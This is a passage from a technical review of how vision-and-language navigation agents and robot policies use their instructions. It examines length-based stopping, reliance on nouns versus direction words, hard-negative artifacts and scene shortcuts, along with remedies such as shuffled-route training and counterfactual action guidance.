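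Yang and colleagues' agents stopped as readily on short routes as on long ones, and walked on when given text for one more move. This counts against a habit of stopping after a usual number of moves. But the agents could still be timing their stops by the length of the instruction, because the text was shortened along with the route. An agent that made one move for every ten words would produce the same results.

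The added sentences provide better evidence. "This is your destination" and "Walk towards the chair" are both four words long. The first raised the probability of stopping by 7 percentage points, while sentences of the second kind lowered it from 65% to 37%. If the agent went only by length, both would have produced the same small change. HAMT therefore responds to the meaning of the last sentence, or at least to its words. But four words are a small part of an RxR instruction, so the length of the whole text could still influence roughly where the agent stops.

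One of the two older agents tested, the version of EnvDrop with CLIP features, was less consistent. It stopped reliably on routes of up to about 16 moves but less often on routes of 16 to 20. An agent that decided when to stop by how far it had gone would be more likely to stop after a long walk, so this one may have lost track of where it was in the instruction.

Stopping is harder for outdoor agents. In *Learning to Stop*, Xiang, Wang and Wang (2020) observed that these agents often walk past the destination even when they are on the right street, and added a separate component to decide when to stop. Schumann and Riezler supplied the correct starting direction and every correct turn, so that their agent only had to choose when to stop. On unfamiliar Touchdown streets, it succeeded on 35.2% of routes with ResNet-18 images and 34.0% without images. The images hardly helped, although Touchdown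 instructions often define the end of the route by something visible, such as a wall with a purple zigzag pattern.

The blind agent stopped correctly on a third of the routes, and it must have used something else to do so. Instruction length alone probably doesn't explain it, because the agent has to stop within one photograph of the goal on routes about 35 photographs long, and word counts rarely predict the stopping point that precisely. The agent may have learned to stop a typical distance after the last turn. That would be another shortcut, and a tester who looked only at counts and length would miss it.

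An agent that stops for the right reason must know how much of the instruction it has carried out. *Robust Vision-Language Navigation with Awareness of Instruction-Execution Progress* (2026) describes an agent that scores each part of the instruction by how likely it is to be still pending. The scores change sharply at the boundary between finished and unfinished parts, and removing landmarks reduced that change from 0.110 to 0.079. So landmarks help the agent track its progress, but most of the change remains without them. The agent could also be inferring its progress from its turns or from the distance it has covered, and relying on distance would be a form of timing.

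### Tests that change the length

No published study appears to have padded or shortened instructions to test whether agents use their length to decide when to stop. Several have changed the length for other reasons.

Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) come closest to a padding test in *Beyond Isolation*. They used a language model to rewrite 1,779 instructions for simulated robots in a concise and a verbose style, and people checked that the targets and the order of actions stayed the same. The concise versions raised success, and the verbose ones left it about the same or lowered it. An agent that timed its stop by the length of the instruction should have stopped too early on the concise versions and failed more often, so the improvement counts against timing. The verbose result is consistent with timing, but equally with distraction by the added adjectives and details. Deciding between these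 explanations would require knowing whether the agents walked further when given the verbose instructions.

*What Should a Navigator Remember?* reports how far an agent travelled when its instruction was shortened. In 174 episodes, an agent with no navigation training received only the last part of its instruction, while the goal stayed where it was. Its average path shrank from 19.4 to 11.3 metres, and its success rate fell from 29.3% to 18.1%. An agent that used the instruction's length to decide when to stop would behave like this, but so would any agent that no longer knew the route. A separate test reworded each of 200 instructions in four ways meant to keep its meaning, one of them terser. The agent's success rate stayed between 24% and 28%, against 27% for the originals.

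Agents without navigation training are also unsuitable for studying this shortcut, because they had no training routes from which to learn a rate of words per move. Their stopping errors are different. *Embodied Agents Take Control* (2026) attributes five of 18 failures to stopping at the wrong landmark on an essentially correct route, with at least 380 moves left each time.

A third kind of evidence comes from testing agents on routes shorter and longer than those they trained on. Jain and colleagues (2019) made double routes by joining R2R routes and their instructions end to end, and in *BabyWalk*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2020) built triple and quadruple routes in the same way. They trained agents on the double routes and tested them in unfamiliar buildings on single, double, triple and quadruple routes, with instructions averaging 29, 58, 91 and 122 words. Success mostly fell on both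 the shorter and the longer routes. The agent FAST, for example, went from 36.2% on double routes to 25.1% on single, 22.1% on triple and 27.7% on quadruple ones.

Success fell on single routes even though they are easier and the double routes used in training are made up of routes of the same kind. An agent used to travelling a certain distance would overshoot single routes. An agent that timed its stop by instruction length should still do well on them, because joining whole routes and their whole instructions keeps the number of words per move about the same. The results therefore point, if anything, to a habit about route length. But success rates don't show where the agents stopped, and all six comparison agents succeeded more often on quadruple than on triple routes, which neither explanation predicts.

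Zhu, Hu and colleagues propose an agent that splits each instruction into pieces and carries them out in turn. The pieces average about 16 words in all four datasets, so the length of the whole instruction no longer matters much to any single decision. This agent transferred better than the others, reaching 35.2% on single routes, compared with 29.1% for the next best. But it also has a new memory and was trained on gradually longer tasks, so the gain can't be credited to removing length as a cue, and the agent could still time each piece.

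The missing test would add words that leave the route unchanged, say 10, 20 and 40, and count the moves the agent makes before it stops. A timing agent would walk further with each addition. A control should replace existing filler with new filler of the same length, in case unfamiliar text alone changes the agent's behaviour. RxR also allows a version without any editing, because most of its English routes have both an American and an Indian description. A timing agent should walk further when it follows the longer one. An agent trained on only the word count and the building's layout would show how often an agent could succeed by using length in place of the instruction's content. Running these tests before and after a remedy would show whether the remedy had made agents more dependent on length.

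## What changes when a navigation agent is retrained with negatives or extra objectives?

Hahn and colleagues measured how much a navigation agent relied on each of several classes of words, retrained it in three ways, and measured again. They didn't test grounding separately, but their results show whether reliance moved from one cue to another.

### An agent that ignored "left" and "right"

The retrained agent is VLN-BERT, a path-ranking agent that Majumdar, Shrivastava and colleagues introduced in *Improving Vision-and-Language Navigation with Image-Text Pairs from the Web*. It is meant for buildings a robot has already explored. A step-by-step agent, EnvDrop, reads the instruction and proposes the routes that VLN-BERT ranks. VLN-BERT's input includes the direction of everything in view relative to both the agent's current heading and the direction of its next move, so it could in principle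 check "turn left" against a route.

Before any retraining, Hahn and colleagues compared VLN-BERT with three other agents on R2R instructions in unfamiliar buildings. Airbert (Guhur, Tapaswi and colleagues, 2021) is a version of VLN-BERT with extra pretraining on pictures and captions from Airbnb listings. Despite its name, Recurrent-VLN-BERT (listed earlier as VLN↻BERT) chooses one move at a time, as does PREVALENT. The thirteen spatial words include "left", "right", "straight", "past" and "through". All figures are success rates in percent.

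| Agent | Full instruction | Nouns hidden | Object words hidden | Spatial words hidden | "Left" and "right" hidden | "Left" and "right" swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLN-BERT (path-ranking) | 55.9 | 43.7 | 50.4 | 55.6 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| Airbert (path-ranking) | 66.5 | 49.9 | 57.5 | 64.6 | 65.8 | 66.0 |
| Recurrent-VLN-BERT (step-by-step) | 62.8 | 43.9 | 54.6 | 49.6 | 54.7 | 46.7 |
| PREVALENT (step-by-step) | 58.0 | 43.2 | 49.4 | 50.5 | 51.6 | 47.9 |

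Swapping "left" and "right" made no real difference to either path-ranking agent, but it lowered Recurrent-VLN-BERT's score by 16 points and PREVALENT's by 10. The layout of the buildings doesn't explain this, since Hahn and colleagues checked every turn on the test routes and found that the agent could have gone another way at 93% of them.

The preference for nouns is real. Nouns make up 28% of an R2R instruction, compared with 7% for "left" and "right", so hiding nouns does more damage to the text, and Hahn and colleagues ran no control with random words. But object words and spatial words make up similar shares, 10% and 13%, and hiding the object words lowered VLN-BERT's performance by 5.5 points, while hiding the spatial words lowered it by 0.3.

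However, their claim that the path-ranking agents rely only on nouns is too strong. VLN-BERT succeeded on 43.7% of instructions with the nouns hidden and on 30.2% with every word hidden, so the other words raised success by 13.5 points. Direction words could account for some of that gain, as a second cue that the agent doesn't need while it can see the nouns. Hiding nouns and direction words together would settle this.

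EnvDrop proposes the routes that VLN-BERT chooses from, and the earlier masking tests found that EnvDrop depends on direction words. Most of the proposed routes may therefore already turn the right way, so VLN-BERT would need only the nouns to choose among them. Its 30% success rate without any instruction fits this explanation, since a walker that sets off in a random direction succeeds about 13% of the time. Hahn and colleagues don't report whether they had EnvDrop propose new routes after the swap. If they kept the old ones, VLN-BERT still benefited from the correct directions, because EnvDrop had used them to propose the routes.

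Human performance offers a yardstick for how much an agent that understands every word should be affected when direction words are swapped. In *On the Evaluation of Vision-and-Language Navigation Instructions*, Zhao, Anderson and colleagues (2021) gave people instructions with randomly changed direction phrases. People's success rate fell from 75.1% to 58.9%, so they still often reached the goal, presumably with the help of the landmarks. Recurrent-VLN-BERT's success rate also fell by about 16 points, though the comparison is rough because Zhao and colleagues also changed words such as "up" and "enter".

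### Three ways of retraining it

VLN-BERT learns in four stages. It trains on plain text, then on web pictures with captions, then on routes with instructions, where it predicts hidden words and hidden parts of the pictures. In the last stage it learns to rank. It scores four routes for one instruction, only one of which is successful, and training minimises

*loss = −log [ e^s(correct) / (e^s(correct) + sum of e^s(wrong) over the wrong routes) ]*

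where *s* is the score of a route. The loss falls whenever the correct route's score rises relative to the others, whatever feature of the routes brings that about. Wrong routes usually pass different things from the correct one, so matching nouns to pictures is often enough.

Hahn and colleagues started every version from the same model at the end of the second stage and reran the last two stages, changing only the remedy.

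The first remedy, taken from Airbert, adds shuffled copies of the correct route to the ranking stage as hard negatives. A shuffled copy contains the same sofa and piano as the correct route, so the agent can't reject it by checking whether the named objects are present. It has to use their order, or something else that shuffling changes.

The second remedy is the auxiliary loss on spatial words. Ordinary pretraining hides 15% of the words at random, and Hahn and colleagues suspected that this gave the agent too little practice with "left" and "right". In the ten extra rounds, they therefore hid only spatial words. They tested this loss on VLN-BERT only in combination with shuffled routes.

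The third remedy used 6,000 instructions derived by rule from the geometry of new routes in the training buildings. A heading change of more than 30 degrees becomes "turn left" or "turn right", one of more than 120 degrees becomes "turn around", a straight stretch becomes "go straight" with a distance in metres, and a change in height becomes an instruction to take the stairs. Nouns are nearly useless for matching such an instruction to its route. But the agent saw these instructions only in the third stage, when it was predicting hidden words and picture regions. It learned to rank from the original human instructions, in which nouns still helped identify the route.

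### What the retraining changed

The first row of the next table shows the success rate with the full instruction, in percent. The other rows show how many percentage points success falls under each disruption, calculated from the success rates that Hahn and colleagues report. These drops are unadjusted because there was no random-word control to subtract.

| | Original VLN-BERT | Shuffled routes | Shuffled routes and spatial-word loss | Generated instructions |
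|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success with full instruction | 55.9 | 59.0 | 60.6 | 54.5 |
| Cost of hiding nouns | 12.2 | 13.2 | 17.3 | 14.3 |
| Cost of hiding object words | 5.5 | 6.0 | 8.3 | 7.7 |
| Cost of hiding spatial words | 0.3 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Cost of hiding "left" and "right" | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Cost of swapping "left" and "right" | −0.2 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| Cost of hiding the whole instruction | 25.7 | 30.0 | 28.7 | 28.8 |
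| Cost of hiding all images | 29.4 | 40.1 | 39.2 | 40.6 |

With the combined remedy, the drop in success rate from the swap grew from about zero to 3.2 points. The drop from hiding nouns also grew, from 12.2 to 17.3 points, or from 22% to 29% of the agent's success rate. The agent became somewhat sensitive to "left" and "right" and depended on nouns at least as much as before, so it added a reliance rather than substituting one for another.

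The performance drop after the word swap is better evidence that VLN-BERT links words to routes than a similar drop would be in most tests. VLN-BERT compares several routes under the same instruction, so if a swapped instruction merely looked odd as text, all the scores should shift by similar amounts and the same route should still rank first. The choice can change only if the swapped words affect some routes' scores differently from others. But Hahn and colleagues didn't report which routes the agent chose after the swap. If it had learned what "left" means, it should have tended to choose routes that turn the other way, not just any wrong route.

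The 3.2-point effect is also small, about 75 of the 2,349 instructions in the test set (783 routes with three instructions each). With the directions swapped, the retrained agent still succeeded on 57.4%, more than the original agent did with the correct directions. The gain in success depended much more on the nouns. It disappeared when they were hidden, with the retrained agent scoring 43.3% and the original 43.7%.

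Training with shuffled routes alone accounted for most of the swap effect, increasing the drop from swapping "left" and "right" to 2.6 points. Adding the spatial-word loss increased it to 3.2, a difference of about 14 instructions, while the drop from hiding nouns grew by 4 points, which is odd for an objective aimed at spatial words. One possible reason is that nouns help the agent fill in a hidden direction. To complete "turn ___ at the piano", it helps to find the piano and see which way the route turns there. The masking test may also be responsible. In the ten extra rounds, mask markers replaced only spatial words, so a marker in place of a noun may have become less familiar and more disruptive. Practice with masked spatial words could also explain why hiding "left" and "right" caused a drop of only 0.2 points in this version, although swapping them caused a drop of 3.2. Replacing the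 nouns with wrong ones instead of hiding them would help separate these explanations.

The generated instructions hardly changed the agent's response to direction words. They were meant to reduce its dependence on nouns, but the drop in performance from hiding nouns grew by 2 points. Success rose from 66.7% to 68.0% in familiar buildings and fell slightly in unfamiliar ones, which suggests that 6,000 more routes through the same buildings mainly helped the agent learn those buildings. The combined remedy lowered success in familiar buildings to 64.9% and raised it in unfamiliar ones.

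All three versions lost about 40 points without images, compared with 29 for the original. They therefore relied more on the images, even the version whose response to the words hardly changed. Hahn and colleagues don't discuss this increase, and it need not mean better grounding. An agent could rely more on images to judge whether a route looks plausible without comparing them with the instruction.

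One entry in Hahn and colleagues' results, which the table above omits, is probably an error. For the combined remedy, they report 43.34% success with verbs hidden, the same figure as with nouns hidden. That would be a loss of 17 points, but no other version of VLN-BERT lost even 1 point when verbs were hidden. The figure also conflicts with their text, which describes the swap as the largest effect apart from noun masking. It therefore doesn't show that the remedy made the agent rely on verbs.

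Hahn and colleagues used the same random seeds for every version and reported one run of each. Sharing a seed doesn't remove chance, because changing the training data alters the course of training from the first update. In *Does VLN Pretraining Work with Nonsensical or Irrelevant Instructions?*, Zhu, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained the step-by-step agent HAMT three times with different seeds. Any two of the agents had the same outcome, success or failure, on only 85% to 88% of instructions. Overall success varied much less, with a standard deviation below 1 point. A drop of about 3 points from the swap in both versions with shuffled routes is therefore unlikely to be chance alone, but differences of half a point between versions mean little.

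Guhur and colleagues trained Airbert with shuffled routes and far more data. In Hahn and colleagues' test, swapping directions lowered its score by only 0.4 points, while hiding nouns lowered it by 16.5. The extra data may have strengthened noun matching so much that directions no longer affected Airbert's choice, or the swap effect in the retrained VLN-BERT may not be typical of training with shuffled routes.

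Hahn and colleagues also tried two of the remedies on Recurrent-VLN-BERT. Adding the generated instructions raised the agent's success by about 1.5 points, and adding the spatial-word loss changed its success by less than 0.1. They suggest there was little to gain because this agent already used all kinds of words. They report no masking tests of the retrained versions, so the agent's reliance on particular words could have changed without much change in its success.

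### Success can rise without better grounding

A tester who measured only success would see a gain of nearly 5 points from the combined remedy and might take it as evidence of grounding. Zhu, Singh and colleagues showed why that inference is unsafe. They pretrained agents on instructions that could teach them little or nothing about the route, trained them further on normal R2R data, and measured their success in unfamiliar buildings.

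| Instructions used in pretraining | VLN-BERT success (%) | HAMT success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No pretraining on routes | 44.3 | 45.8 |
| Correct instructions | 54.7 | 57.8 |
| Words shuffled within each sentence | 55.8 | 58.1 |
| Instructions randomly reassigned to other routes | 54.2 | 51.8 |
| Blank instructions | 28.7 | 27.2 |

Pretraining VLN-BERT on instructions from other routes worked almost as well as pretraining it on the correct ones. Nonsense made from random filler words and the names of objects detected along the route also worked almost as well, at 54.5%. Mismatched instructions hurt HAMT more, lowering its score by 6 points, but it still did better than with no pretraining. Blank instructions made both agents worse than no pretraining, so the agents needed some language, though it didn't have to describe the route. Zhu, Singh and colleagues conclude that the number of routes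 matters more than the quality of the instructions. Hahn and colleagues' results count against that conclusion, because adding 6,000 routes with accurate generated instructions didn't improve VLN-BERT.

Their measurements also bear on the spatial-word loss. After normal pretraining, HAMT filled in 73.7% of hidden words correctly in unfamiliar buildings. After pretraining on randomly reassigned instructions, where the pictures could not have taught it anything about the missing words, it filled in 72.9%. It must have predicted nearly all of them from the surrounding text. "Left" may be an exception, since "turn ___ at the piano" reads equally well with "left" or "right", and the agent has to look at the route to choose correctly. But Hahn and colleagues did not report how often their agent recovered spatial words, or how often it could do so with the pictures hidden. Without those two figures,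 we can't tell how much the extra objective made the agent use the pictures.

Better word prediction also did not improve navigation. Shuffling the words within sentences lowered HAMT's accuracy at predicting hidden words to 49.7% but left its navigation success unchanged. Success can therefore rise as an auxiliary loss falls without the lower loss being the cause.

### How negatives give themselves away

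Hard negatives carry a different risk, because creating one can leave artifacts that let the agent recognize it as a negative without comparing the instruction with the route.

An agent can distinguish a correct route from shuffled copies without using the instruction. A real route passes through neighbouring rooms, but shuffling its images may put the bathroom between two views of the same hallway. Suppose an agent subtracts 5 from the score of any route whose images don't follow on from one another, and otherwise gives every route the same score. Given the correct route and two copies shuffled this way, it assigns the correct one a probability of 1 / (1 + 2e⁻⁵), or about 99%, so the loss is close to zero.

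HAMT's pretraining suggests that this can happen. In one pretraining task, the model has to pick the route that matches an instruction. According to *History Aware Multimodal Transformer for Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2021), it chooses between the correct route and four negatives, two from other instructions and two made by shuffling the correct route. Guessing among all five would be right 20% of the time, and guessing after ruling out the shuffled routes would be right 33% of the time. In Zhu, Singh and colleagues' experiments, HAMT reached 96.4% after normal pretraining and 36.5% when every instruction in pretraining was blank. Agents pretrained on the wrong instructions scored 36% and 37%. The most likely explanation is that all these agents recognised shuffled routes from the images alone, though nobody has reported their accuracy on shuffled routes separately.

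Training VLN-BERT with shuffled routes raised success by 3.1 points in Hahn and colleagues' experiment and by 2.7 in a similar one by Guhur and colleagues, who also found that adding two ordinary wrong routes instead of two shuffled ones gave no improvement. Learning to spot impossible routes cannot explain these gains, because every route the model chooses from when navigating is possible to walk. It evidently also learned something about the order of a route that carried over to real choices.

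Guhur and colleagues gave each agent one correct instruction and ten corrupted versions and asked which fitted the route. A random choice is right 9.1% of the time. In unfamiliar buildings, Airbert did better than VLN-BERT when the corrupted versions swapped nouns within the instruction (61.1% against 52.3%), as expected if it had learned the order of landmarks. But its lead was nearly as large when other nouns replaced the original ones (66.6% against 58.7%), a test in which knowing the order doesn't help, so its extra training data probably account for much of the difference. When "left" and "right" were switched, Airbert scored 49.8% and VLN-BERT 45.3%.

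Even VLN-BERT picks out the correct directions far more often than chance, although swapping them doesn't affect its navigation. Direction words may affect its scores too little to outweigh a difference in landmarks between two routes. Or some corrupted instructions may read badly, in which case the agent could reject them without looking at the route.

### Does learning to reject one mismatch help with another?

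If negatives teach an agent to compare words with routes, practice on one kind of mismatch should help at least somewhat with related kinds. Zhao and colleagues collected the data needed to check this. To grade machine-written directions automatically, they built a model that scores how well an instruction fits a route, and trained versions of it on different sets of negatives. The model doesn't navigate, but its task is close to VLN-BERT's.

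Three kinds of negative come from editing the instruction. A direction swap changes direction phrases, an entity swap exchanges the things named, and a phrase swap removes, repeats or reorders parts of the text. Three more come from editing the route. A viewpoint swap replaces one panorama with a nearby one, a random walk keeps the first or last two panoramas and chooses the rest at random, and a reversal runs the route backwards.

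The table gives the probability, in percent, that the model scores a good instruction-route pair above a bad one, so guessing gives 50. Every version also trained on ordinary mismatches, in which an instruction is paired with another instruction's route. The last column shows results on real instructions, where the bad ones are machine-written directions that most people failed to follow to the goal.

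| Extra negatives in training | Direction swap | Entity swap | Phrase swap | Viewpoint swap | Random walk | Reversal | Real instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.1 | 71.0 | 70.8 | 65.3 | 84.9 | 90.2 | 69.7 |
| Direction swap | 89.0 | 72.0 | 70.7 | 65.9 | 85.0 | 91.0 | 68.9 |
| Entity swap | 70.3 | 92.7 | 71.3 | 65.2 | 84.4 | 90.9 | 68.5 |
| Phrase swap | 70.1 | 72.5 | 85.5 | 65.5 | 83.3 | 90.1 | 70.5 |
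| All three instruction edits | 85.1 | 88.6 | 82.5 | 64.9 | 84.3 | 90.7 | 70.4 |
| Viewpoint swap | 70.7 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 94.6 | 94.6 | 91.9 | 72.1 |
| Random walk | 70.5 | 71.5 | 71.0 | 81.7 | 95.1 | 91.6 | 70.9 |
| Reversal | 71.0 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 65.3 | 86.3 | 91.9 | 69.7 |
| All three route edits | 71.7 | 71.4 | 69.8 | 92.4 | 94.8 | 92.2 | 69.4 |
| All six | 84.6 | 86.7 | 82.2 | 89.1 | 94.3 | 93.3 | 73.7 |

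Learning to reject one kind of mismatch hardly helped with rejecting others. Training on direction swaps raised the score on direction swaps by 18 points and on entity swaps by 1. The only clear exception was viewpoint swaps and random walks, where training on either one improved the score on the other. For all other pairs, training on one kind changed the score on the other by less than 2 points.

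Training on direction swaps wouldn't be expected to teach a model about objects. But if the model had learned to check "turn left" against the turns in a route, it should also have become better at rejecting routes with different turns, and its random-walk score only moved from 84.9 to 85.0. Training on entity swaps should likewise teach a model to notice when the named things are missing from the pictures, but it didn't help with viewpoint swaps at all. This second result is weaker evidence that the model wasn't comparing instructions with routes, because a panorama taken a few steps away often shows the same furniture.

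Telltale marks in the edited examples would produce this pattern. Zhao and colleagues designed their edits to be hard to recognise without the pictures and the route, but some probably aren't. The edits treat "around", "left" and "right" as interchangeable, so "take a right" can become "take a around". Edited routes may also be recognisable, because R2R's routes are all shortest paths and a random walk usually isn't. A viewpoint swap can also produce a detour or a jump, which might be why these two kinds of training help each other.

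Other results from Zhao and colleagues support this. Two early versions of the model trained on all six edits but judged each pair of instruction and route separately as good or bad. They scored between 83 and 96 on the artificial mismatches but only 58 and 59 on real instructions. Zhao and colleagues then added a contrastive loss, which trains the model to score a correct pair above other combinations of the instructions and routes in the same batch. In the better of the two versions, this raised the score on real instructions from 59 to 68 and lowered the scores on five of the six artificial tests. Evidently, much of what the early versions had learned about artificial mismatches did not help with real ones. The test on real instructions is also flawed, because all its bad instructions are machine-written and most of its good ones are human-written, so a model could score somewhat higher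 by recognising the style.

Training on all six kinds of edit raised the score on real instructions from 69.7 to 73.7, more than training on any single kind did. When Zhao and colleagues used this model to select training data for a navigation agent, the agent did better than with a random selection of the same size. Mixing the negatives may keep the model from relying on any single sign of editing, or the model may just learn the signs of all six kinds and a little about instructions.

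Zhao and colleagues report no version trained with the routes hidden. Such a version could reject edited instructions only by their wording, so its score would show how much of the 89.0 on direction swaps required seeing the route. Training with the instructions hidden would similarly show how much of the score on edited or shuffled routes required reading the instructions. Hahn and colleagues could also have run this second check on VLN-BERT, by testing whether the retrained agent could tell shuffled routes from real ones with every word hidden.

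Research on text search has examined such marks more closely. In *When Hard Negatives Hurt*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to rank documents by their relevance to a query. Some hard negatives were real documents that shared many words with the query, and others were documents a language model had written to look relevant when they were not. This evidence comes from a task without pictures or movement, but the training loss has the same form as VLN-BERT's.

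Models trained with only the generated negatives scored about 0 out of 100 for ranking quality on three benchmarks and 7 on the fourth, while models trained with real negatives scored between 56 and 77. The relevant documents were all real, so a model could reduce its loss by distinguishing human from machine writing, which doesn't help it search through real documents. Mixing the two kinds of negative gave a slightly better result than real negatives alone on one benchmark and worse results on the other three.

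Early in mixed training, the generated negatives contributed about as much to the loss as the real ones. Their contribution later fell to less than a thousandth of its starting value, while the real negatives stayed difficult. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to the style of the generated text. Content must also have played some part, since about a quarter of the generated documents formed their own clusters, often because they were vague or off topic, and a model can rightly reject those as irrelevant.

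The repair had the language model identify why a document answers a query and then break one of those reasons, and it added a training term that makes the similarity scores of generated negatives overlap with those of real ones. With both changes, generated negatives improved on real negatives alone by 1 to 3 points on all four benchmarks. In navigation, the closest equivalent to a real negative is a wrong route from the agent's own list, which is a possible walk like the correct one and shows no signs of editing. But VLN-BERT's original training already included such routes, and an agent can reject most of them by their landmarks. A useful negative would therefore have to be a real walk past the same landmarks with a different turn.

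## Can robot policies be made to listen to the instruction instead of the scene?

A robot policy often doesn't need its instruction. If every training picture of a closed cabinet came with the command to open it, the policy can learn to open a closed cabinet whenever it sees one. In this scene shortcut, the policy does the task it associates with the scene, regardless of the instruction.

In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how well a policy can do without instructions. They trained one VLA with instructions and another on camera images alone. On 24 simulated tabletop tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark, the first succeeded in 47.8% of trials and the second in 44.6%. On LIBERO, the policy without instructions also did nearly as well as the normal one in suites where each scene had a single task, with success rates of 90.2% against 97.8% on the spatial suite and 99.6% against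 98.8% on the object suite. In the goal suite, where ten tasks share a scene, its success rate was 9.8% against 97.4%, about what it would get by picking one of the ten tasks at random.

These results show that the benchmarks hardly require instructions, but not whether a policy trained with instructions ignores them. Lian and colleagues also trained both versions on recordings of real robots and tested them in a simulator that looks quite different. The version without instructions almost never succeeded there, while the normal one succeeded in 55.2% of trials. They present this as evidence that visual shortcuts fail in new surroundings, but it also suggests that the normal version benefited from its instructions.

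A more direct test is to remove the instruction from a trained policy's input. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng et al., 2026) did this with three VLAs on LIBERO. Average success fell from 97.1% to 69.1% for OpenVLA-OFT, from 96.9% to 51.7% for Physical Intelligence's pi-0.5, and from 94.2% to 18.5% for the same company's pi-0. An empty instruction is also unfamiliar input, which probably explains much of pi-0's drop, since a policy trained without instructions can do well on three of the four LIBERO suites.

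### New requests in familiar scenes

Giving the policy a different instruction avoids that problem. Fang and colleagues built LIBERO-CF (for "counterfactual"), a benchmark of 50 tasks that keeps LIBERO's scene layouts but asks for a different task that the robot could do in the same scene. Some tasks involve an object that was only background in training, some a different object or a longer sequence of steps, and some objects absent from the fine-tuning data. For both the requested task and the scene's original task, the benchmark records whether the gripper touches the target object and whether the robot completes the task. A tester can therefore distinguish a policy that does the old task from one that just handles objects poorly.

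All three policies mostly did the original task. Pi-0.5 touched the named object in 30.8% of trials and the original object in 65.6%. It completed the requested task in 13.2% of trials and the original task in 60.9%. OpenVLA-OFT touched the named object in only 4.7% of trials. When Fang and colleagues removed the original object from one set of scenes, the three policies touched the named object in 64.4% of trials on average, up from 39.0%. The original object had evidently been drawing the arm away from objects it could otherwise reach.

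Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, got an even more lopsided result when they asked four policies, including pi-0.5, for a different visible, reachable object in LIBERO's object suite. The policies went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and for the requested one in 0.5% to 13.0%. The pattern was similar on real robots. But replacing the whole instruction with a random sentence cut pi-0.5's success at the original task from 98.2% to 64.9%, while replacing only the nouns with random ones left it at 96.6%. In these scenes, pi-0.5 seems to need a sentence of the usual form, but which object the sentence names hardly matters.

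### Inventing instructions the robot could have followed

One remedy is to break the link between scene and task in the training data. If the same picture appears with several instructions, each requiring a different movement, the policy can no longer predict the right movement from the picture alone. Recording such demonstrations is expensive, so *CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) generates them from existing recordings.

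The method starts with recordings of robots driving through buildings and outdoors. A simple rule splits each recording wherever the robot turns, then labels each piece with a basic command such as "turn left", "go forward" or "stop". A vision-language model writes instructions that describe what the robot did. At each split, the model also proposes something else the robot could have done, such as "turn right at the orange table" when it actually went straight, and names the basic command this would require. A small policy that only knows the basic commands then turns that command into eight steps of movement. The resulting training example pairs the original image with the new instruction and movement.

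Glossop and colleagues generated 86,000 such movements and fine-tuned a VLA on them together with the ordinary data. They compared it with an otherwise identical VLA trained without the invented examples, giving both 27 instructions in three real environments. The invented examples raised success by 27 percentage points, roughly doubling it. They also doubled success for a robot arm working among distracting objects. Without distractors, the two arm policies did about equally well, as one would expect if the scene alone identified the task.

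Human judges accepted only about 70% of the invented instruction labels and 60% of the labels describing what the robot had actually done. Most errors were in how the movement related to the surroundings, such as an invented turn that would have led to a collision.

A bigger concern is which words the policy learned to use. Glossop and colleagues justify the method with a lower bound on how much an instruction tells a policy about the right movement once it has seen the picture:

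*information from the instruction ≥ variety of basic commands for the picture − uncertainty about the basic command after reading the instruction*

The method makes the first term large by inventing several commands per picture, and the second small by giving each instruction a definite command. But the first two words of "turn right at the orange table" give the basic command, so a policy could use all the information in the bound by obeying them and ignoring the table. The driving tests partly address this, because some of them required the robot to stop within half a metre of a named object in an unfamiliar place. Glossop and colleagues didn't test pairs of instructions that share their direction words and differ only in the object, so how much the object words contribute is unknown.

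### Amplifying the difference the instruction makes

Fang and colleagues' own remedy, counterfactual action guidance (CAG), leaves the trained policy unchanged. At each decision it computes two movements, one from the picture and the instruction and one from the picture alone. The difference between them is what the instruction contributes, and CAG enlarges it:

*movement = movement without instruction + ω × (movement with instruction − movement without instruction)*

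Setting ω = 1 gives the original policy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the familiar bowl is on the left and the requested cup is on the right. The arm would move 10 cm left from the picture alone and 4 cm left with the instruction, so the instruction shifts the movement 6 cm to the right. ω multiplies that shift, so the arm moves 1 cm left at ω = 1.5 and 8 cm right at ω = 3. Fang and colleagues used 1.5 for the pi models and 3 for OpenVLA-OFT, which depends more on the scene. Larger values made the arm less accurate.

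The movement without an instruction can come from the same policy with its instruction removed, or from a second policy trained on images alone. The second option generally worked better but used about twice the memory. The table shows results for the second option on LIBERO-CF, averaged over the four groups of tasks. Each cell gives the percentage of trials without guidance, then with it.

| Policy | Touched the named object | Touched the original object | Completed the requested task | Completed the original task |
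|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 → 11.3 | 83.6 → 65.4 | 0.4 → 2.1 | 78.6 → 41.0 |
| pi-0 | 28.8 → 37.3 | 63.0 → 52.0 | 9.6 → 10.4 | 45.0 → 25.8 |
| pi-0.5 | 30.8 → 46.3 | 65.6 → 52.2 | 13.2 → 21.7 | 60.9 → 36.2 |

Guidance weakened the scene shortcut in every policy but improved instruction following by much less. OpenVLA-OFT's completion rate fell by 38 percentage points on the original task and rose by only 2 points on the requested one, so in most of the trials where guidance stopped the arm from doing the original task, it completed neither. Pi-0.5 improved the most at following the instruction, but even with guidance it completed the original task more often than the requested one.

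CAG can only amplify the effect an instruction already has on the policy, whether that is moving the arm towards the object or triggering a memorised movement. A related method, common for image generators, randomly removes the text prompt during training so that the model learns to work with and without it. When Fang and colleagues trained pi-0.5 this way and applied guidance, the arm touched the named object in 9.5% of trials in one group of tasks, down from 39.3% for the unmodified policy. Training without instructions had apparently given the policy more practice at inferring the task from the scene.

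On a real robot, Fang and colleagues fine-tuned pi-0.5 with 20 demonstrations of one task per scene and at most one demonstration of each alternative, then randomised the object positions between trials. On average, guidance raised the rate of reaching for the right target by 9.4 percentage points and the success rate by 17.2. In a scene with tape, mustard and a can of Pringles, where the robot had mostly practised picking up the tape, it reached for the requested mustard or Pringles in 14 of 20 trials without guidance and in all 20 with it. Memorised positions can't easily explain that result, because the objects moved between trials. The robot did worse with three identical white cups. Asked for the left or right cup, it took the familiar middle one in 15 of 20 trials without guidance and in 12 with it.

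### Teaching the movements before the words
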